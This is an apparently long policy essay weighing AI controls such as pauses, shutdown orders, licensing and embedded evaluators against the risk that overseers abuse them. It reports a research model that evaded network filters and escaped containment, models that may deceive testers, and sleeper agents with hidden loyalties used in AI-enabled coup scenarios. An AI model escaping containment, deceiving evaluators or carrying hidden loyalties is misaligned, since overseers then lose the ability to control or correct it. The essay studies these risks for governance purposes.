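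David Cole, another American law professor, raised a moral objection to Ackerman's plan, which would have let the government detain people without the usual grounds for suspicion. Cole argued that such detention is wrong however short the emergency is. His objection is much weaker against a pause on AI training, which need not involve detaining anyone.

### Why an AI pause would be hard to end

A flood visibly ends, but the danger that prompts an AI pause may not. Suppose a government halts the training of more capable models and a year passes without a catastrophe. Supporters and opponents could both claim that year as evidence, either that the pause worked or that there was never any danger. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms may have improved, so lifting the pause could look riskier than it did at the start.

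A law that authorizes a pause has to say who bears the burden of proof. A pause that lasts until someone proves advanced AI is safe could last indefinitely, because even a model that passes every available test may have learned to deceive its testers. If officials can extend the pause only by proving that catastrophe is still likely, it could end while the danger remains, because nobody can test that claim by experiment.

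A time limit avoids this problem by ending the pause regardless of the evidence, possibly at the worst moment. Under Ackerman's timetable, 21 senators could restart AI development after six months, so AI companies would need to persuade only that many. Six months is unlikely to be enough to solve a research problem that has resisted years of work. If Congress voted once a year instead, the 80% requirement would first apply in the fourth year, but an abusive government would have three years before it faced the strictest check. Whether the longer timetable is better depends partly on how a time limit changes the total risk from AI and the people overseeing it.

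Renewal votes would also cause a problem if rival countries paused together, because each government would know when the others would next vote. A government that expected the American vote to fail would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare its own training runs, which would make the others less willing to renew the pause.

The evidence may also be secret, because the best proof that a model is dangerous might be a test in which it designed a weapon. Most legislators would then vote on a summary written by officials who might want to prolong the pause, or to end it so that a favoured company can resume work. Ackerman's opposition-led committee would help if its members could question the testers directly and see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

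### The case for a narrow power prepared in advance

Supporters of a pause power can fairly reply that most of this history concerns powers over people. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* lists censorship, warrantless home searches and the domestic use of soldiers among the powers governments often gain in emergencies. A ban on large training runs includes none of these and would not help a president jail an opponent or cancel an election.

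The disaster study gives this reply some support. When Bjørnskov and Voigt examined each type of power separately, the power to suspend basic rights was most clearly associated with extra deaths. The power to seize property and censor the media, which they measured together, had no statistically clear association. Stopping a company from using its chips is more like restricting property than suspending basic rights.

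This reply works only if the pause stays narrow. Barnett's version might also require officials to monitor AI researchers, which is a power over people. A law could let the limit on computing continue with yearly votes, but end any power to question or monitor researchers after two months unless a larger majority renewed it. If the monitoring power lapsed, the ban on large training runs would remain but be easier to evade.

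A government may also act without a power prepared in advance. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency*, found that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them. Governments also improvise without a formal declaration. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different*, report that during the pandemic India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree without involving parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. The order that took Fable 5 offline was similarly improvised.

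Preparing emergency powers in advance does not guarantee that governments will use them well. The 2026 study of the pandemic found more unlawful conduct where constitutions gave governments more generous emergency powers. If a power to pause AI is prepared in advance, it should therefore be limited. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021) argues that many people should have to agree before a state of emergency begins, that the government should gain few extra powers from it, and that officials should have to answer for their decisions afterwards.

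Requiring many people to agree before using a kill switch would be dangerous, because the switch may have to stop a runaway model within minutes. The same requirement would be much less dangerous for a pause. Training a leading model usually takes weeks or months, so a legislature could spend several days debating whether to stop the next one. If a model escaped during the debate, officials would need a shutdown order rather than a pause.

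## When a company holds the switch

If a model escapes, officials can order a shutdown, but the company that runs the model usually has to carry it out. Companies also decide when to stop models they have not released. So the five assumptions already apply to companies, whatever Congress does. Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet, because the company that controls the switch also built the system it may need to shut down.

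### OpenAI's September pause and its halt system

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to question an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about another two and a half hours to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

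OpenAI now has a central halt system for its research, called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the halt works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models. Researchers therefore don't have to write an off-switch into each program. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too.

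The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. In September, a person saw the alert within about 18 minutes. A faster switch would not have shortened any time staff spent working out whether the alert was serious.

The people who decide on OpenAI's safeguards all answer to OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not let the government stop a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Yet the main model in the July attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI had no plans to release.

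### Promises that a company can rewrite

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. Its framework committed it to pausing development if a model's hacking abilities reached a level it calls "Critical", and the company judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed that risk, Fortune (2026) reported. The promise seems to have worked, but OpenAI also announced that day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI still decides what the framework requires.

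In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. On 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that the company had nevertheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time for security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

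A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, so it has a strong reason to keep the pause short. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A pause required by law would avoid much of this problem, which is one of the better arguments for giving the power to a government.

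### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders used to do most of their model testing shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

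METR did something close to this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

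The visit showed why access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

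The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable safety reason, since a guide to speeding up AI research could make the race worse, but a company would also want to hide the same information from competitors. METR could still tell readers when its findings depended on evidence they could not see.

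Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September, but the scheme the company announced in November is narrower. Its four assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). The terms come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

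| Assessor | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models subvert controls | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
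| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with staff whom OpenAI approves | No results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Helps to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Transluce's restriction is serious because an internal model caused the July incident. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the public will have to rely on that committee to act.

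Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor in OpenAI's new safety program can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the program falls short of the pledge but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to give assessors access.

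An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because the company can decline to invite it back. METR has no legal right of access like a bank examiner's, so it depends on the company's permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise.

### How licensing can favour incumbents

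A law could give evaluators that right by making inspection a condition of a licence to build frontier models. The companies would then have a strong incentive to influence whoever issues the licences.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each large company, so it will pay lobbyists to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. He tested this on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were long enough that trucks were less of a threat.

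Established companies can also gain from rules written by honest officials. If the tests for a licence cost $20 million a year, they would use 0.2% of an established company's $10 billion revenue but 20% of a start-up's $100 million. Officials also need technical advice, and the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. A standard based on those companies' methods may be sensible and still keep out a rival with a different approach.

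The evidence on regulatory capture since Stigler is mixed. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, admitted no new major carriers between 1938 and 1978. But Congress then took away its control over entry, even though most large airlines objected. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence, and that a partly captured regulator can still serve the public better than no regulator.

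A leading lab's support for licensing is a reason to look closely at the terms the lab asks for, but it does not prove that licensing is a bad idea. Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and a company that expects regulation anyway may lobby to make it as hard to use as possible.

### Anthropic's proposed shutdown threshold

Anthropic's talks with lawmakers in October 2026 show how hard it can be to tell a safeguard from a loophole. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Politico report that the terms would let the federal government shut down a model that posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a catastrophic cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

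An outside monitor working under the Commerce Department would judge whether a model was about to meet these conditions, and would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce would then decide whether to take the evidence to a federal judge, who would make the final decision.

Anthropic had complained that the June export order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts, and this proposal would require both technical evidence and a judge. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, uses almost the same figures as the proposal to define a catastrophic risk, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has adopted similar numbers. But California's law uses them to decide which risks companies must plan for and report, not when the government may intervene.

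Wilkins objects that the scheme would give AI labs significant discretion. Its threshold for government action is high. The AI Kill Switch Act, by comparison, would allow an order after 10 deaths or $100 million of damage, and in some cases without any harm. Under Anthropic's terms, the government probably could not have acted against the model that attacked Hugging Face. The model had escaped control, but there is little sign that it was about to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The June order against Anthropic would probably have failed the test too, since weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

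The proposal is broader than the Act in one respect, because the government could act on evidence of a threat before the model had done anything wrong. It would also make a politically motivated shutdown much harder. But its procedure suits a model awaiting release better than one that is already spreading. Amodei himself complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A captured Commerce Department could also easily protect a company by ignoring the evidence.

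### Private regulators as an alternative

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed instead in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

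This would keep day-to-day oversight away from politicians, and private regulators could probably hire experts and update their standards faster than a government agency. The obvious danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for credit-rating agencies willing to rate their mortgage securities highly. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations. That might work, but it again requires trusting a government body, which would now have to detect misconduct through a private auditor's reports. The plan also offers little help in an emergency, because losing protection from lawsuits does not stop a running model.

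### Whether a company should be able to refuse a government

Companies can also restrain governments. Anthropic acted as an unelected check on an overseer when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

The case for allowing such refusals is that a government planning something abusive usually needs help. After the attacks of September 2001, the phone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, while larger companies cooperated. Officials can hide a programme from voters and most legislators more easily than from the company they need to run it, so a company's refusal may be the only objection anyone makes in time. But if its competitors cooperate, the refusal may protect very few people, as Qwest's did.

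The case against letting companies hold the switch is that voters cannot remove a chief executive. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not that was wise, a businessman had made a military decision for a country under invasion. Another executive might refuse in order to protect sales in China or to hurt a politician they dislike. A veto over the army's AI would also help an executive who wanted power for themselves.

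The timing of a company's refusal makes a large difference. If the company states its limits before signing a contract, the government can buy elsewhere, and the public can judge both sides. Cutting off a system that soldiers already depend on is much more dangerous, because they may have no time to find a replacement. Anthropic's refusal was closer to stating limits in advance, because the company had no means of disabling the Claude models that the Pentagon was already using.

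This distinction weakens as the market becomes more concentrated. If one company's model were far ahead of the others, the company could determine what the government was able to do simply by refusing to sell. Its terms of service would then be a stronger but less accountable safeguard against abuse. Congress could reduce the need for such a veto by deciding what kinds of AI surveillance to allow.

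## When the overseer is the source of the catastrophe

A company's refusal to help restrains a government only if the government needs that help, as governments so far always have. A ruler who wants to cancel an election depends on soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could remove much of that dependence. Controls on AI might then do nothing about the worst danger, or add to it, because the people operating the controls would also be the ones misusing AI or losing control of it.

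### How a few people could seize power with AI

The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper covers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

AI systems could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Suppose an army hurriedly buys autonomous weapons during a crisis. Their developers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first, so in some situations the weapons will carry out an illegal order. Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a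 few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Imagine that the head of an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later, the army buys weapons that these models designed. Its testers examine the weapons carefully, but the tampering happened long before, and the models may know how to pass the tests. Researchers have already built crude "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put one into a prominent product unnoticed because of the technical work required, but this obstacle shrinks as AI does more of that work.

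Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. They could use these systems to hack the army's robots, many of which might share the same flaw, or to build weapons in a factory with no human workers to raise the alarm. This possibility bears most directly on AI safety controls, because a good reason to keep a dangerous model from the public is also a reason to limit it to a few trusted people, and senior officials and executives can usually get themselves included. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 only to selected organisations was a mild and defensible example of such a limit.

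### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Forethought proposes that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone tamper with later models. It also recommends that several companies supply the army's AI and that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Under its proposals, auditors would search the training data, code and finished model for hidden loyalties, and developers would record a digital fingerprint of each model to reveal any later change. Security measures would have to work against the chief executive as well as outsiders. Legislators from all the major parties would learn what the strongest systems can do.

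One recommendation is that autonomous weapons have a remote kill switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. The switch can protect the public from an overseer, provided the right people hold it. But a president who held it alone could disable the units that would have defended parliament.

The rule "obey the law" is also hard to apply when a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law is, as they might during a coup. A weapon that refuses orders it considers illegal is harder for an honest commander to control, and if its judgement is poor, the army has a misaligned weapon. A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Forethought answers that many potential plotters are opportunists who might never try unless they happened to have the means.

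In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Daniel Filan suggested to Davidson that fear of misalignment could deter coups, because a plotter has to spread the AI widely and trust it with an army, which is a terrible idea if it might have goals of its own. Davidson agreed that this gives some hope, but he expects companies to deploy their AI everywhere anyway because they won't worry enough about misalignment.

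Davidson also argued that subverting an army's AI would be hard in practice, because the army will probably use hundreds of specialised systems instead of copies of one model, and someone would have to subvert many of them without the military noticing. The military already looks for Chinese tampering, so it might find a company's tampering too. Davidson estimated a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but called the figure "very made up".

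### Why past tyrannies ended

A coup would do far more harm if nobody could ever reverse it. The economist Bryan Caplan examined that possibility in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour and control almost every part of life. The main ones were short-lived, unlike ordinary authoritarian governments, and Caplan asked whether this was luck.

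Nazi Germany ended in military defeat after less than 13 years, with no serious internal opposition to Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions of their people starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, failed succession and resistance as ways such states have fallen. Caplan gives resistance less weight because the later Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

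Caplan thinks the successors softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its officials loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them.

AI could remove some of these ways for a tyranny to end. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AI did the strikers' jobs. The effect on succession is less obvious. Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would make a tyranny last longer, because he saw the real threat as secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He imagined brain scans might one day expose such people. An AI system that had read everything an official wrote for twenty years might be a cheap substitute, although ambitious sceptics would learn what not to write. A ruler could also leave AI systems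 in charge of carrying out his wishes after his death.

A closed country might not fall behind either. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that a dictator could keep free markets but put loyal AI at every important decision point, gaining the economic benefits of democracy without democracy itself. He had not worked out whether this would succeed. If a stronger and freer country still existed, it could defeat the dictatorship.

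That is why Caplan most feared a world government, which would have no free neighbours. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. The evidence for these numbers is thin, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. An AI treaty with inspectors is far from a world government, but he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating one.

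Caplan thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world, because other countries would copy it too quickly. Forethought is less confident, because if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government in practice, without anyone having agreed to one.

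### Bostrom's conditional case for surveillance

Some people argue that the world may nevertheless need much more surveillance. The best-known version of this argument is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough from its present condition. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting more than a decade.

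Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use it regardless of the punishment, governments would have to stop practically all of the roughly 8,000 such people alive today. In the system Bostrom describes, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious.

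Bostrom does not recommend building this surveillance system now. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says the case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is. But a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so governments that wanted such a system would have to build it beforehand and keep it on standby. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, but does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

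*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want a global catastrophe. This is true but not very reassuring, because one person with a sufficiently destructive technology is enough to cause one. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critic gives a better reply, arguing that surveillance helps only if the government uses it to stop the attack and does no greater harm with it afterwards. The critic doubts that any familiar kind of government would do both. Good vaccines might also protect people from an engineered pandemic without surveillance.

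Bostrom also acknowledges that watching citizens does little about dangers that come from states themselves, and that stronger domestic control might make conflict between states worse. This limit matters more for AI. If building a catastrophic AI system takes a huge data centre, the builders will be governments and large companies, and there is no need to put cameras on everyone else. Bostrom's argument will be much stronger if a few chips are eventually enough, because AI will then be more like the glass-and-battery bomb.

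### Whether strict compute control leads to permanent authoritarian rule

Opponents of strict controls on AI chips sometimes argue that the cure could be worse than the disease. Their argument has four premises:

1. To prevent dangerous AI, an overseer would have to control most of the world's advanced chips and know what people do with them.
2. That would give the overseer great power over everyone who depends on computing.
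3. Sooner or later, someone would use this power to stay in office permanently.
4. Nobody would then be able to remove them.

The need for such wide control depends on how much computing a dangerous model takes. Inspectors can check uranium at a power plant without knowing what anyone does with the electricity, but AI chips have many legitimate uses, and there is no known way to pick out only the dangerous ones while keeping everyone else's work private. Today, a limit on the very largest training runs affects only a handful of companies, but that will change if algorithms keep improving. At a threefold improvement every year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites, a training run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 400 in five years. The first premise is therefore weak now but gets stronger the longer the controls last.

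An official who licenses every chip has much more power than one who can only forbid enormous training runs. But the greater danger is probably that the overseer exempts itself. It would then have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which is what someone plotting to seize power would want. A halt that also stopped the government's own projects would deny those systems to everyone, including future dictators.

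Someone would plausibly abuse the power eventually, particularly in a country where democracy is already weakening. But abuse usually falls far short of permanent rule. The officials in Zhengzhou who misused the health codes wanted to prevent a protest, and their superiors punished them within weeks.

The hardest part to establish is that a ruler's power would be permanent. Control over chips does not by itself stop a ruler from dying, losing a war or choosing a reformer as successor. Permanent rule would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials, or expose the sceptics among them. A genuine halt would prevent or delay the development of that AI, although today's systems could already help a government analyse its surveillance data.

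The argument is therefore strong against a system that monitors almost every chip while the government keeps building more powerful AI for itself, but much weaker against a narrow limit that also binds the government.

### A government that stops everyone but itself

Overseers could cause a catastrophe even if none of them wants power and all of them are trying to protect the public. Suppose a private lab briefly loses control of a model, and an alarmed government halts all private training of more capable models. Officials believe that a rival country is six months behind, so they move the best researchers and 200,000 chips into a secure national project that is exempt from the rules on the usual national-security grounds. A year later, testers find signs that the project's new model is deceiving them. Fixing the problem would take eight months, but the officials decide that they can spare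 only two, and the model escapes.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The people running a program with that purpose would find it awkward to stop.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Merging the Western labs would end most of the racing between them. Pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous point. A single project could also use the government's best security against theft.

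Each of these advantages might disappear. China could respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. A merger justified by the need to beat China would make a pause politically harder, even with a longer lead. A single project would also attract more determined spies. The public would lose the experts at rival companies who have the skill and the motive to expose a competitor's mistakes. If the project's own AI systems helped audit its models, hidden loyalties in those systems could corrupt the audit.

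Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but is very unsure. This conclusion depends partly on an estimate that misalignment has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project, if they thought it would really slow down. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, also grants that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

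The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought suggests a central body limited to the first stage of training and safety testing. It would have to share its models with competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep several companies but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Davidson told AXRP that several well-regulated projects would probably carry the lowest risk of a coup, but that a single project could be safer than the present situation if its designers took that risk seriously. Forethought points out that checks on a single project are a matter of policy, so the people running it might ignore them once the project is very powerful.

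### How the four measures fare in four scenarios

The table below assumes that a national government adopts each measure and exempts its own military and intelligence systems. It also assumes that the captured regulator is protecting one leading company, whose model is dangerous. The exemption matters most for a pause. If rival states could verify that a pause also stopped the government's own project, the pause would help rather than harm in the last two columns.

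| | Private lab loses control | Captured regulator | Authoritarian government | Government project loses control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | Helps: the lab can stop the model if it is still on known machines | Does nothing: the regulator never sends the order to the favoured company | Harms: officials can cut off AI services that critics rely on | Does nothing: officials would have to order themselves to stop |
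| Chip tracking | Helps a little: it shows where the lab's chips are, but cannot turn them off | Does nothing: the regulator knows where the company's chips are and ignores the danger | Harms: it shows officials which independent groups have computing power to seize | Does nothing: the project's chips are not on the register |
| Licensing | Helps: testers may find the problem before release | Harms: rivals lose their licences, so more people depend on the dangerous model | Harms: officials can demand help with surveillance in return for a licence | Does nothing: the project needs no licence |
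| Pause | Helps: the lab cannot train a more dangerous successor, though its current model keeps running | Harms: the favoured company gets an exemption and extends its lead | Harms: the government alone continues to build stronger AI | Harms: outside experts fall behind and are less able to spot the problem or help contain it |

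## Weighing misalignment risk against abuse-of-oversight risk

A measure that helps when a private lab loses control of a model, but harms people under an authoritarian government, may still be worth having if the first case is much more likely or much worse. A simple formula makes this comparison explicit and helps show which quantity people disagree about, even though nobody knows the right numbers.

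### A simple formula

A control is worth having if

m × r × H > [1 − (1 − a)^T] × A

where

- m is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the control
- r is the share of that risk the control removes
- H is the harm the catastrophe would do
- a is the chance of serious abuse that the control adds each year
- T is the number of years the control lasts
- A is the harm the abuse would do.

The chance of getting through one year without serious abuse is 1 − a, so the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − a)^T. The chance of at least one serious abuse in that time is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^T.

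Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that a control removes 30% of that risk but adds a 0.3% chance of abuse each year. Suppose also that the two harms are equally bad, so only their probabilities matter. The control removes 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 percentage points, of catastrophe risk. It adds about 1.5 points of abuse risk over five years, which makes it worth having, but about 5.8 points over 20 years, which makes it do more harm than good. It breaks even at about ten years.

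The result depends heavily on a, as this table of added abuse risk (in percentage points) shows:

| Added chance of abuse each year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 9.6 | 18 | 39 |

### What published estimates can supply

Researchers and forecasters have estimated both kinds of risk, but they asked about very different outcomes.

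| Who and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at top AI conferences, 2023 | An outcome as bad as human extinction from advanced AI | 38% to 51% of them gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| A panel of experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | A major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | More likely than not |
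| Bryan Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government that emerges within 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 more | 5% |
| Stephen Clare for 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | Below 1% |
| Tom Davidson, 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10%, which he called "very made up" |

The summit's median of 25% is high partly because of who attended. In the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one commenter objected that the group was heavily selected for shared beliefs, and a reply called this fair for an event about existential risk. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* included superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, but a "major harm event" can be much less severe than extinction.

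Estimates of the chance of lasting tyranny are lower, but very little work has gone into them. 80,000 Hours called its calculation "highly simplified" and knew of nobody who worked entirely on the problem. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports that Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus gives a considerably higher chance to a broader outcome, in which such a regime controls a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future.

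None of these figures is an estimate of *a*, the abuse that an AI control would add. When the US think tank CFR surveyed about 350 experts for a 2026 report, they named regulatory capture and democratic backsliding among their top concerns. That suggests many experts take abuse seriously, but a ranking of concerns doesn't provide a value for *a*.

The older guesses allow a rough check on the example. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.005% a year. His 25% estimate for a world with only one country is about 0.03% a year. Even the higher rate is a tenth of the figure in the example and would add only about 0.6 points of risk over 20 years. Caplan wrote long before today's AI, which could make the true figure much higher.

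Less extreme abuse is more likely but less harmful. The research on states of emergency implied that, if the link is causal, a democracy's yearly chance of starting to erode might rise from 2% to 3.5%. Over 20 years, an extra 1.5% a year adds up to about 26 points. If erosion is a twentieth as bad as extinction, that is equivalent to about 1.3 points of extinction risk. Combining the probability of ordinary abuse with the harm of permanent tyranny makes almost any control look terrible, while combining the probability of a major AI accident with the harm of extinction exaggerates the benefit of controls.

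### Whether a short control only delays the danger

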